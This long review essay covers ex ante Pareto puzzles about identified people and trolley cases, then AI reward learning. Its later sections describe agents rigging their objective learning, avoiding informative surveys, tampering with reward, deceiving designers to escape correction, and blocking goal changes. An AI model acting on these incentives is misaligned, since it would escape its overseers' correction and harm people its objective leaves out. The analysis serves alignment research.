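The case against giving identified people any priority is that an unidentified person who dies loses just as much, and that a policy favouring identified people will sometimes save fewer lives. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued along these lines in 2009, in a debate over whether to spend limited AIDS budgets on prevention or treatment. Their side seems stronger, at least for public decisions. A known-only objective that required identification would go much further than Frick, Daniels or Hare, because they all give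 weight to unidentified people's interests and this objective would give those interests none.

### How names can change who expects to gain

An agent can respect unidentified people by asking whether an act is a good gamble for each of them. The *ex ante Pareto principle* says that an agent shouldn't choose an option if another gives everyone at least as good an expected outcome and gives someone a better one. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argued that the principle is incomplete because a person's prospects can depend on the designator, the name or description used to pick them out.

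Suppose Ann and Bob are in two hospital beds, and each is equally likely to be in bed 1. A treatment would give the patient in bed 1 a benefit of 3 and the patient in bed 2 a loss of 1. Without it, both would get 0.

| Designator | If Ann is in bed 1 (1/2) | If Bob is in bed 1 (1/2) | Expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Bob | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| The patient in bed 1 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
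| The patient in bed 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Ann and Bob both expect to gain, so the principle seems to require the treatment. But the patient in bed 2 expects to lose, and that patient is either Ann or Bob.

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani describes a similar case in which a doctor has a single dose of medicine for two patients. The doctor knows them as Alice and Belinda and also as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, but doesn't know which surname belongs to whom. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient and half a dose is worth 4. If the whole dose goes to Ms Smith, who arrived first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 5, compared with 4 if the dose is split. But Ms Jones's expected benefit falls from 4 to 0.

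Mahtani objects to a rule that uses people's ordinary names and ignores descriptions, because anyone can turn a description into a name. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight. Let "Frank" name Ann if it landed heads and Bob if it landed tails. Frank is a real person, and someone who has seen the coin could tell the agent so much about him or her that the agent would know more about Frank than about Ann. Mahtani also rejects a rule that uses whichever designators the agent has the most information about. She calls it "capricious (and open to manipulation)", since learning something trivial about a person could change which policies the principle forbids. The same objection applies to a known-only objective that counts people only once the agent has enough information about them.

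Mahtani considers two repairs, both limited to sets of designators that the decision-maker knows to cover everyone exactly once. The *subvaluationist* reading says that a policy is better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one such set. But this makes the principle almost equivalent to maximising total expected welfare. Suppose six people have expected welfare of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 under a policy, which adds up to 12. Someone has rolled a die, and the decision-maker doesn't know the result. Mahtani defines six new designators that rotate through the six people according to the result. Each designator is equally likely to refer to any of them, so its expected welfare is 12/6 = 2. Under another policy with a total of 9, each designator's expected welfare is only 1.5. The policy with the higher total is therefore better for everyone under these designators, however unevenly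 it distributes welfare among the six people.

Mahtani prefers the *supervaluationist* reading, on which a policy must be better for everyone under every such set. On this reading, the principle doesn't recommend the treatment in the hospital example, because the patient in bed 2 loses. The principle still applies when everyone does well or badly together. Suppose a risky policy gives two people either 9 each or 0 each, with equal probability, and a safe policy gives them 4 each. The risky policy is better for both under any designators.

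Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, agrees that uncertainty about names shouldn't make a policy look better for everyone, but thinks this repair is too strong. In the earlier case of one dose for two patients, splitting the dose would do almost no good, so tossing a coin for it seems both fair and better for each patient. But if we call the eventual winner "Ms Lucky" and the loser "Ms Unlucky", Ms Unlucky expects nothing from the toss and would do slightly better if the doctor split the dose. The principle then no longer supports the coin toss, and Bovens argues that adding two names shouldn't have that effect. This is a good objection to the claim that Mahtani's reading preserves the principle's original appeal. But her version doesn't forbid the coin toss, and a doctor could still defend it because it is fair and has a much higher expected total.

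Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, is less worried by Mahtani's puzzle, comparing it to a familiar one in the logic of knowledge and expecting a similar solution. Ninan discusses a related case, in which people know lottery tickets by number or by colour but don't know which number goes with which colour. Kowalczyk also notes that the puzzle doesn't threaten a version of the principle based on objective probabilities. For example, if Ann is already in bed 2, her objective probability of being there is 1, whatever the doctor believes, so she and the patient in bed 2 have the same prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) return to the puzzle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* and defend the principle.

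Mahtani's puzzle doesn't affect an objective that adds up everyone's expected welfare. In the hospital, the total is +2 whether the doctor uses names or beds. A known-only objective avoids the problem only if its list of individuals is complete. The treatment is worth +1 if the agent knows only about Ann, +3 if it knows only about the patient in bed 1, and −1 if it knows only about the patient in bed 2. An agent with an incomplete list can therefore decide differently about the same treatment depending on whether the hospital keeps its records by name or by bed.

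### Three people in suitcases

Many moral theories sometimes forbid an act that is the best gamble for everyone. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that these theories are mistaken and that an agent should do what is best in expectation for everyone. Kowalczyk discusses a small version of one of Hare's cases. A runaway trolley is heading for two suitcases, and a third suitcase is on a footbridge above. Each contains one of three people, A, B and C, but nobody knows who is in which. If you push a lever, the third suitcase will fall and stop the trolley, killing the person inside but saving the other two. Pushing the lever cuts each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

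If everyone knows that A is on the footbridge, many people see the choice differently. Pushing is then plainly against A's interests, and they think it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving two.

Hare's argument derives a choice about a group from choices about individuals. Suppose there is a second track with its own trolley and the same arrangement of suitcases, all full of sand. One button moves A to the matching position on the second track, and other buttons do the same for B and C. Pressing any of them also makes the second footbridge suitcase fall and stop the second trolley. A's button therefore cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. It seems right to press it, and likewise B's and C's. Pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever in the original case, so it seems right to push the lever too.

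Kowalczyk objects that the choices may not be separate. Suppose you know that if you press A's button, you will also press the others, and that if you don't, you will press none. Deciding whether to press A's button then amounts to deciding whether to push the lever, so an opponent of pushing the lever can refuse to press A's button.

Kowalczyk compares several views by whether they tell you to push when identities are hidden and when they are known:

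| View | Identities hidden | Identities known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissivism: no special rule against harming | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology: harm only if the act is best for everyone in expectation | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology: don't harm even then | Don't push | Don't push |
| Hare's view | Push | Either |
| Setiya's view | Either | Don't push |

Hare thinks that once you know who is who, the reasons for and against pushing become incommensurable, meaning neither set is stronger and they aren't equal. Kieran Setiya instead thinks they are incommensurable when you don't know who is who, because it is hard to weigh a person's survival against their autonomy.

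### When identities are about to be revealed

Ex-ante deontology seems like an attractive compromise because it permits a gamble that is good for everyone involved but protects anyone who becomes a known victim. Kowalczyk tests it with a case in which you learn partway through who is in which position.

In Case One, it is 12:00 and identities are hidden. Everyone will look out of their suitcases by 13:00, and the trolley will arrive at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so it will work only if you start pushing now and keep going. If you stop at 13:00, the person on the footbridge will realise how close they came to being killed and will suffer mild trauma. The rule applies as follows:

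1. At 12:00, pushing cuts everyone's risk of death, so the rule tells you to start.
2. At 13:00, you see who is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in that person's interest, so the rule tells you to stop.
3. The two people on the track die, as they would have if you had walked away at 12:00, and the survivor now has the trauma as well.

Following the rule is certain to leave one person worse off than walking away would have, and to benefit nobody.

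An obvious response, which solves Case One, is to take your own future choices into account. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice*. At 12:00, you foresee that you will stop at 13:00, so starting to push gives everyone a 2/3 chance of death and a 1/3 chance of trauma. If you walk away, they have the same chance of death but a 1/3 chance of surviving unharmed, so you walk away.

It doesn't solve Case Two, where the lever works smoothly and you can push it at either 12:00 or 13:00, but you can't leave before then. If you push at 12:00, the two survivors will have to listen to the dying person scream for an hour and will suffer mild trauma. Pushing at 13:00 would avoid this. But you know that by then you will have seen who is on the footbridge and will refuse to push. The choice at 12:00 is therefore between these prospects:

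- If you wait, everyone has a 2/3 chance of death and a 1/3 chance of surviving unharmed.
- If you push now, everyone has a 1/3 chance of death and a 2/3 chance of surviving with mild trauma.

If the trauma is mild enough, pushing now is better for everyone, and the rule requires it. But pushing now is certain to be worse for two people than waiting and then pushing, and better for nobody. You harm them to act before free information arrives. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because you expect your informed self to make a choice that you now reject.

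Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, adds a case in which you know who is where but can take a pill to forget. The people in the suitcases don't know who is where, but they understand your rule. If they care only about themselves, they will all beg you to take the pill, because you will then push the lever and cut their risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Under your rule, you should therefore destroy relevant knowledge.

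These cases resemble the moving index, but here the incentive to avoid learning comes from a rule that treats the same people differently once their positions are known. A, B and C count equally at every stage, so the list of beneficiaries doesn't change, and fixing it at the start would not remove the incentive. An agent that only minimised expected deaths would have no reason to hurry in Case Two, because pushing results in one death instead of two whether it happens before or after 13:00.

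Kowalczyk considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to deny that you could have waited and then pushed, since you know you would have refused. Kowalczyk replies that nothing outside you prevents it. Another is to say that at 12:00 you should already judge the options by the information you will soon have. But you don't have it yet, and the case can be changed so that it doesn't yet exist. For example, a random mechanism could reshuffle the suitcases between 12:00 and 13:00, while you decide at 12:00 whether to commit yourself to pushing later.

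*Resolute choice*, which means carrying out the plan that was best for everyone when you made it, works in both cases. In Case Two, you wait until 13:00 and then push whoever is on the footbridge. Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended a view of this kind. Resolute choice avoids needless trauma and gives you no reason to avoid information, but it makes the past matter in strange ways. Suppose that in 1990 you foresaw that you would face the footbridge choice in 2020, with everyone's positions in plain view. Whether you may push in 2020 would depend on whether in 1990 you had also foreseen who would be where. It is also unclear how far back you should look. And you could no longer be confident that it is wrong to push a known person off a bridge, because such a plan might once have been in everyone's interest. Anyone using a fixed index similarly has to choose a starting date and stick to it.

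Hare's and Setiya's compromises also have this problem. In Case One, both views allow an agent to start pushing at 12:00 and stop at 13:00, which causes pointless trauma. In Case Two, an agent who follows Hare might settle the incommensurable choice at 13:00 by tossing a coin. Waiting would then give each person a 1/2 chance of death, compared with 1/3 if the agent pushes at once, so everyone has reason to want an early push. Setiya's view permits an early push but doesn't require it. The difficulty also arises outside rules about harming. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and some of them judge how well off people are by their expected welfare instead of by how things turn out. As Gustafsson argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, this version of the view can also lead, over a series of choices, to prospects that are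 worse for everyone.

The remaining alternative to permissivism is ex-post deontology, which says not to push in either case. It gives no reason to avoid learning who is where, but Kowalczyk argues that it has its own sequential problem. In the Timer Case, a timer controls who moves to the second track, and you have four chances to stop it:

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track |
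| --- | --- |
| 12:00 | Nobody, and whoever survives suffers mild trauma |
| 12:30 | A, B and C |
| 13:00 | A and B |
| 13:30 | A |
| Never | Nobody |

At 13:30, stopping the timer would help A and affect nobody else, so you should stop it. At 13:00, you foresee this, so the only effect of stopping then is to help B as well. At 12:30, by the same reasoning, the only effect of stopping is to help C. At 12:00, you know that if you wait, all three people will move, which is equivalent to pushing the original lever. Ex-post deontology forbids that, so you have to stop the timer immediately. But stopping it then is certain to benefit nobody and to leave the survivor worse off than if you had never stopped it.

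Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up constraints on harming. This conclusion rests on the assumptions that you should do what is best for a person when nobody else is affected, and that you expect to act permissibly later if you have done so up to then. A determined opponent of pushing could reject one of these assumptions, or accept the small loss in the Timer Case. It is harder to defend a constraint that applies only once the agent learns who the victim is. Such a constraint leads an agent to act before it learns this, and sometimes to forget it, in cases where both permissivism and ex-post deontology would let the agent wait and find out.

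### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, propose a principle against changing one's mind on learning who is affected. If you know that you would rightly prefer one option to another however the facts turned out, you should prefer it now. They also hold that you should choose an option if full information might make you prefer it and would never make you prefer the alternative, and that you should be indifferent now if you would always be indifferent with full information.

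Their main example concerns Adam and Bill, two ten-year-olds who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them medicine. She can give both boys a medicine that leaves each with considerably impaired sight, which has a utility of 0.8. Or she can give both a riskier medicine that will leave one with perfect sight, which has a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment, which has a utility of 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to end up with perfect sight. The riskier medicine therefore has an expected utility of 0.825 for each boy, so she should choose it according to ex ante Pareto.

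Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, she would choose the safer medicine for his sake, and she would do the same for Adam. She therefore knows that she would choose the safer medicine if she had full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. If each boy had a guardian who knew no more than Teresa, both guardians would agree to the riskier medicine, but only because neither would know how it would affect his own child. With full information, at least one of them would refuse.

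The principle only requires the decisions before and after learning who would be lucky to match, so it doesn't itself imply a preference for equality. An agent that added up the boys' utilities would choose the riskier medicine both times, by 1.65 to 1.6. The principle also doesn't apply when the best choice depends on the missing facts. If only Adam needed medicine, Teresa would want the riskier one if he was going to be lucky and the safer one if he wasn't, so she would have to weigh the odds as usual.

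The original reservoir example is also outside the principle's scope, because an all-affected agent would share if the settlement exists and divert if it doesn't. But the principle does apply when the agent knows that the settlement exists and is unsure only which bank it is on. An agent that files by site would share whichever bank it found the settlement on, but it diverts until it knows which. This violates the principle if the agent regards its informed ranking as the right one. A moving-index agent doesn't violate it, because by its present standards its informed successor counts the wrong people. The principle therefore helps the people downstream only if the agent already accepts that they matter.

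The principle can also be applied to the suitcases, although Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave cases of imposed harm aside. It implies that if you would be right to refuse to push once you knew who was on the footbridge, whoever it is, you should also refuse while identities are hidden. Kowalczyk reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that because pushing is appealing when identities are hidden, you should also push when they are known. Hare denies that the two choices must match, because he thinks an agent can reasonably resist the judgment of its better-informed self when the reasons are incommensurable. Kowalczyk replies that this might excuse you from deferring to that self, but doesn't explain why you should try to avoid becoming better informed.

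Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve begin with a decision about breast cancer screening. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routinely giving mammograms to women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that for each woman the expected harms, such as those from follow-up tests, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would greatly help the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Nobody could say in advance who they were. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that officials shouldn't treat the small expected benefit to each woman of forgoing screening as enough to settle the question.

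Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider three objections to their principle. The first is that the riskier medicine gives Adam and Bill an equal chance of perfect sight, which is fair in itself. They don't decide whether it is. If it is, they say, Teresa should include this fairness in her description of the outcomes, so that the unlucky boy ends up with a severe impairment but had an even chance of perfect sight. She should then ask which outcome she would prefer with full information, and it might be the outcome of the riskier medicine. This reply protects the principle but makes it less decisive, because the answer now depends on how much a lost chance is worth.

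The second objection is that if Adam and Bill were adults who wanted the riskier medicine, respect for their autonomy would favour giving it to them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that deferring to poorly informed preferences doesn't clearly promote autonomy. They add that the medicine is Teresa's to use, so choosing the safer one wouldn't interfere with any decision the men have a right to make.

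Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve largely accept the third objection, which is that a decision-maker may be acting as someone's agent. A doctor shouldn't advise a patient to have a test that is likely to do her more harm than good, even if a policy of testing would help the worst-off women. But they argue that members of the Task Force are also public officials with a responsibility for fairness. They imagine a policy that takes money from services that modestly benefit every woman and spends it on reducing false positives, until screening is no longer a net burden to anyone who has it. Officials might have reason to choose this policy even if it was a slightly worse gamble for each woman than no routine screening. Doctors could then recommend the test in good conscience.

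The agency objection is also the best defence of a reservoir manager who considers only the townspeople. If the town employs the manager, the town may be entitled to some loyalty. That loyalty could support a fixed list of beneficiaries, but it would apply whether or not the manager knew who lived downstream. It therefore doesn't explain why 50 people should start to count when the manager learns which bank they live on.

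## How an agent can influence whom its objective counts

Whom the reservoir agent serves depends partly on what it chooses to find out. A similar problem arises in machine learning. A good objective is hard to write down in advance, so many researchers want agents to learn their objectives from people. An agent that acts on its objective while still learning it may be able to steer what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define when an agent can do this and show what it might give up to do so.

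### Learning an objective while acting on it

In their framework, an agent takes a fixed number of turns. On each turn it acts and then observes something, and the complete list of its actions and observations is its *history*, *h*. A *reward function* R gives every complete history a score. The agent has several candidate reward functions and a *learning process*, which assigns each candidate a probability after each complete history. It also has a probability for each environment it might be in. It picks the policy with the highest value:

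Value of a policy = Σ P(h given the policy) × Σ P(R given h) × R(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over candidates. Each history is therefore scored by the objective the agent will have learned by the end of it. An end-read index works the same way, so the framework's results apply to it directly.

Their main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily to bankers, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor one pays 1. How much control the child has depends on what it expects its parents to say:

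| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father | Learning process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

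With the last set of beliefs, the child already knows both answers, so it learns nothing by asking. It chooses its own objective by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother and gets 10.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with, meaning the average of the candidates, weighted by their final probabilities. This must hold at every stage of the history. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function depends only on the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

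P(R given h) = Σ P(R given the environment) × P(the environment given h)

If the parents agree, the right objective is fixed before the child asks, and the child can learn it from either of them. If all four combinations of answers are possible, then in one environment the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. In that environment, banker becomes the right objective if the child asks its mother, and doctor if it asks its father. The environment alone doesn't determine the objective, so the child can influence it by choosing whom to ask.

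### The reservoir agent's choice of objective

The reservoir agent has two candidate objectives, a town-only objective and one that counts all 150 people. The table shows the probability that the agent ends up with the town-only objective.

| | End-read index | All-affected objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No survey | 1 | 1/2 |
| Survey finds the settlement | 0 | 0 |
| Survey finds nobody | 1 | 1 |
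| Average if the agent surveys | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the end-read index, surveying lowers this probability from 1 to 1/2, so the process is riggable. The right-hand column shows the all-affected objective as a learning process too. Whether the settlement exists determines which candidate is right, and an agent that hasn't surveyed gives each a probability of 1/2. This process is uninfluenceable, and averaging the two candidates again gives a value of 250 for diverting without a survey. A fixed index is also uninfluenceable, because the town-only objective has a probability of 1 whatever the agent does. An uninfluenceable objective can therefore still leave out the people downstream.

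The threshold makes the end-read process riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that explains the framework, describes a similar fault. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. It could ask one at random and adopt the answer as its objective. This is a proper learning process, although it may well teach the AI the wrong thing. Alternatively, the AI could work out which guard is truthful and adopt that guard's answer only once it is certain. This plan is riggable, because if the AI is almost sure that the truthful guard will say cake, and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating just short of certainty. An end-read agent with a threshold of 0.9 can likewise stop looking when it reaches 0.89.

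A small addition to an agent's abilities can also make a sound process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a hypothetical bot that controls access to the secret part of a forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. Letting the bot seek out users and ask them for the password is safe. But if it can also send them other messages, it has a reason to tell them the password and then let them in.

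### Manipulating an unriggable process

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss determines whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward function without changing which side it will play, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, it has a 1/2 chance of ending up with the function that rewards a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the function.

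A list of beneficiaries can have the same weakness. Suppose a drought will hit either the east bank or the west bank, with equal probability, and a clerk will then add the people on the affected bank to the reservoir agent's list. If the agent can tell the clerk beforehand to add the people on the other bank instead, it can ensure that it counts the people the drought spares, even though each bank still has a 1/2 chance of joining the list.

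In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that the two conditions differ in the way that individual and average effects do in statistics. The agent's decision doesn't change the objective in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable. If it is merely unriggable, the changes average out to zero, as with the chess agent, which changes its objective every time but in opposite directions.

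Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove that the two conditions are almost equivalent. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives each observation the same probability and leads to the same expected reward function after each complete history. The agent behaves identically under both, though the counterpart may require a larger set of possible environments.

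A 2021 post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, explains this by comparing two cases. In the first, all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. In the second, a ghost has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities in both cases, but in the second the answer depends on a fact outside its control. New information can make the first case riggable. If the child finds its mother's diary, it may learn that she is likely to say "banker", while its forecast for its father stays the same. It can then rig the process by asking her. In the second case, finding the ghost's diary changes the child's forecast equally for both parents. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore depends on a coincidence that new information tends to remove.

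The theorem offers limited reassurance because the counterpart behaves the same way as the original agent. The chess agent's counterpart also reverses its reward function and loses on purpose. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds that the larger set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. In the chess case, these would include an environment where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves its reward function alone and tails if the agent reverses it.

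### Accepting a certain loss

With a riggable process, an agent may choose an action that is certain to lower its reward under every candidate objective. Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, but that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father is better under either function, giving 10 rather than 9 under the banker function and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function. But the child still asks its mother, because it will then get 9 under the banker function, whereas asking its father would give it 1 under the doctor function.

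Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss. For any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions with others, keeping the rest of the process the same, so that the best policy accepts a certain loss. An agent with a riggable process therefore won't always accept such a loss with the candidates it actually has.

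The reservoir agent can influence whom its objective counts with its existing candidates. Suppose a survey will go ahead automatically unless the agent spends 100 units of the townspeople's welfare to stop it. An end-read agent expects 800 if the survey goes ahead and 900 if it stops the survey and then diverts, so it stops the survey. But it could have let the survey go ahead and diverted regardless of the result. That plan scores 1,000 under the town-only objective, compared with 900 for stopping the survey and diverting. Under the objective that counts all 150 people, the scores are −500 and −600. Stopping the survey is therefore worse by 100 under both objectives, whatever the survey would have found. The agent stops it anyway because it will judge itself by a different objective if the survey finds someone.

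### The counterfactual method and the gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by giving the agent the objective it would have learned under some default policy. They illustrate this with an agent that must maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the function is the one someone put there an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If it is whatever will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it is whatever would have been there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but that message is not evidence about its objective.

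They tried the method in a simulated world of 4 × 3 squares. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. The father is one square to the west, the mother is two squares to the east, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two functions.

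The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its objective is always the one she would name, whether or not it asks her. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as the correct objective when they compare the two agents. They trained both by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up, and the table lists the scores of the best policies.

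| What the parents would say | Standard agent's policy | Score by its own measure | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
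| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the standard agent already knows its mother's answer, but it wastes four moves going to hear it because it can't count itself as a banker for certain until it has asked. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, it asks its father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

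The case where both parents would say "doctor" is the most like the reservoir case. The agent knows what the answer would be and that, once it heard the answer, only the stethoscope would be worth having. So it asks nobody, takes the money and credits itself with half the banker's reward. The reservoir agent would behave the same way if it counted only people whom a survey had entered in a register. Even if it was certain that the settlement existed, it wouldn't survey, because surveying would reduce its score from 1,000 to 600.

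These simulations are very simple, and the experimenters set the rewards and the parents' answers by hand. They illustrate the theory well but give little evidence about how often agents trained in other ways would avoid questions.

The results of the counterfactual method depend on the default policy. If the reservoir agent's default is to survey, its objective includes the people downstream whenever a survey would find them, which gives the same values as the all-affected objective. If the default is to leave the valley unexplored, the objective counts only the townspeople, as it would under a fixed index. Both versions are uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues note that designers must define a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

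### What "riggable" leaves out

Riggability is a property of a learning process, not of an agent's behaviour. For any process, a designer could write a single reward function that gives each history the score it would get from the objective learned in that history. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from this combined function whether the original process was riggable.

For the end-read reservoir agent, the combined function gives Divert −500 if a survey has found the settlement and 1,000 otherwise, and it always gives Share 600. An agent that maximised this function would have one fixed objective that it could not rig, but it would still refuse the survey and divert the water. The idea of rigging helps explain why the agent refuses the survey, but the harm downstream is the same under either description.

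A critical commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a reward function that measures how much a human teacher smiles. If the agent is certain from the start that this function is correct, nothing it does can change its objective, so the learning process is unriggable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter argues that the definition of unriggability needs further constraints, perhaps based on a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

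### Motivated value selection

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) anticipates much of this framework. It considers agents whose current values influence which values they learn later. Such an agent might ask leading questions or wait to ask until the person answering is tired. In the main example, an agent thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

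A naive agent judges its future actions by its present values, which give each cake or death half a point. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5. If it asks, it has a 1/2 chance of baking one cake, worth 0.5, and a 1/2 chance of causing three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is worth only 1 on average, so it doesn't ask. A moving index produces the same behaviour for the same reason.

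An agent that judges its future actions by its future values would ask, because it would value asking at 2, the average of 1 for one cake and 3 for three deaths, each at full value. But it can still wrongly avoid asking if it can predict the answer. If it has worked out that the answer will be cake, asking is worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5 because its values remain evenly divided until someone tells it the answer. The end-read agent has the same kind of incentive to remain ignorant.

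Armstrong's first remedy is a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's current probability that a value is correct must equal the probability it expects to have after any action it might take. This is close to the later definition of unriggable, and Armstrong shows that it isn't enough. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If it makes three of the easier one, its expected score is 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder one is right, it will make one of that and score 1. It therefore avoids the source, even though hearing this would leave cake and death equally probable, because it doesn't yet know which is harder.

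Armstrong responds by requiring the equality to hold given any fact, such as "cake is the hard one". This stronger condition would also rule out the chess agent's trick because, given that the coin lands heads, reversing the reward function changes the probability that the agent wants white to win from 1 to 0. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

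A second design makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values by compensating it for them. When its utility function changes from u to v, its score becomes:

v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

For example, a reservoir agent with a moving index expects 1,000 from the autumn decision if the summer letter doesn't arrive. If the letter arrives, the agent will share and score 600 by its new objective. The formula subtracts this 600 and adds 1,000, so the agent expects 1,000 either way and has no reason to intercept the letter. However, the agent gives no weight in advance to anything it will value only later, so in spring it would sacrifice all the welfare of the people downstream for the smallest gain to the town.

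### Hiding the objective from the agent

Another design tries to make use of an agent's preference for ignorance. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, describes an "oblivious agent", which has a hidden utility function that it can use to score its options but can't inspect. Its total score is the hidden function's score minus a penalty for what it knows about that function. The design imposes three constraints:

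- The agent can't examine or modify the hidden function.
- Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score that the function gave the expected result.
- It can't delete anything else from its memory.

Garcia argues that this agent will try to do what its designers want. If they see it misbehave, they will correct it, and the correction will reveal something about the hidden function and so incur the penalty. The agent can avoid this by predicting what they would approve of and doing that. It will also avoid analysing its own past choices for clues, because it could never forget what it worked out. Garcia claims that the method works with any hidden function and improves as agents get better at predicting people.

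The size of the penalty is a serious difficulty. Suppose the hidden function gives 10 to an action the designers would hate and 4 to one they would like. If the designers are certain to notice and correct the bad action, any penalty above 6 will deter it. If the agent has a 0.9 chance of hiding the action, the penalty must exceed 60, and if the chance is 0.99, it must exceed 600. Garcia says that some penalty is always large enough unless the agent is certain that it can deceive people. This is true for any given level of confidence, but designers would have to set the penalty in advance, and no finite penalty is large enough for every level.

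An oblivious agent also protects outsiders only if its designers are likely to find out about them and object. Suppose the reservoir agent's hidden function is the townspeople's welfare, so Divert scores 400 more than Share. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the designers will learn about the harm downstream and correct the agent, it will share only if the penalty exceeds 4,000. The agent would do better if the designers never learned that the settlement existed.

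Garcia acknowledges that an oblivious agent might try to change its designers' intentions, and that it is unclear whether a large language model could satisfy the constraints. The proposal has no experimental support. In 2024, Garcia thought it probably could not yet be tested, because no agent understood other minds well enough.

### Research since 2025

Recent studies address neighbouring problems and don't test riggability directly. One of these problems is how to let people correct an agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to preserve people's ability to make corrections while removing the agent's incentive to block or provoke them. The method has three steps:

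1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any change to its goal, so that it has no reason to pay for another way to prevent one.
2. Score each action by how well the agent predicts it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all changes, even when it actually accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate score.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting changes.

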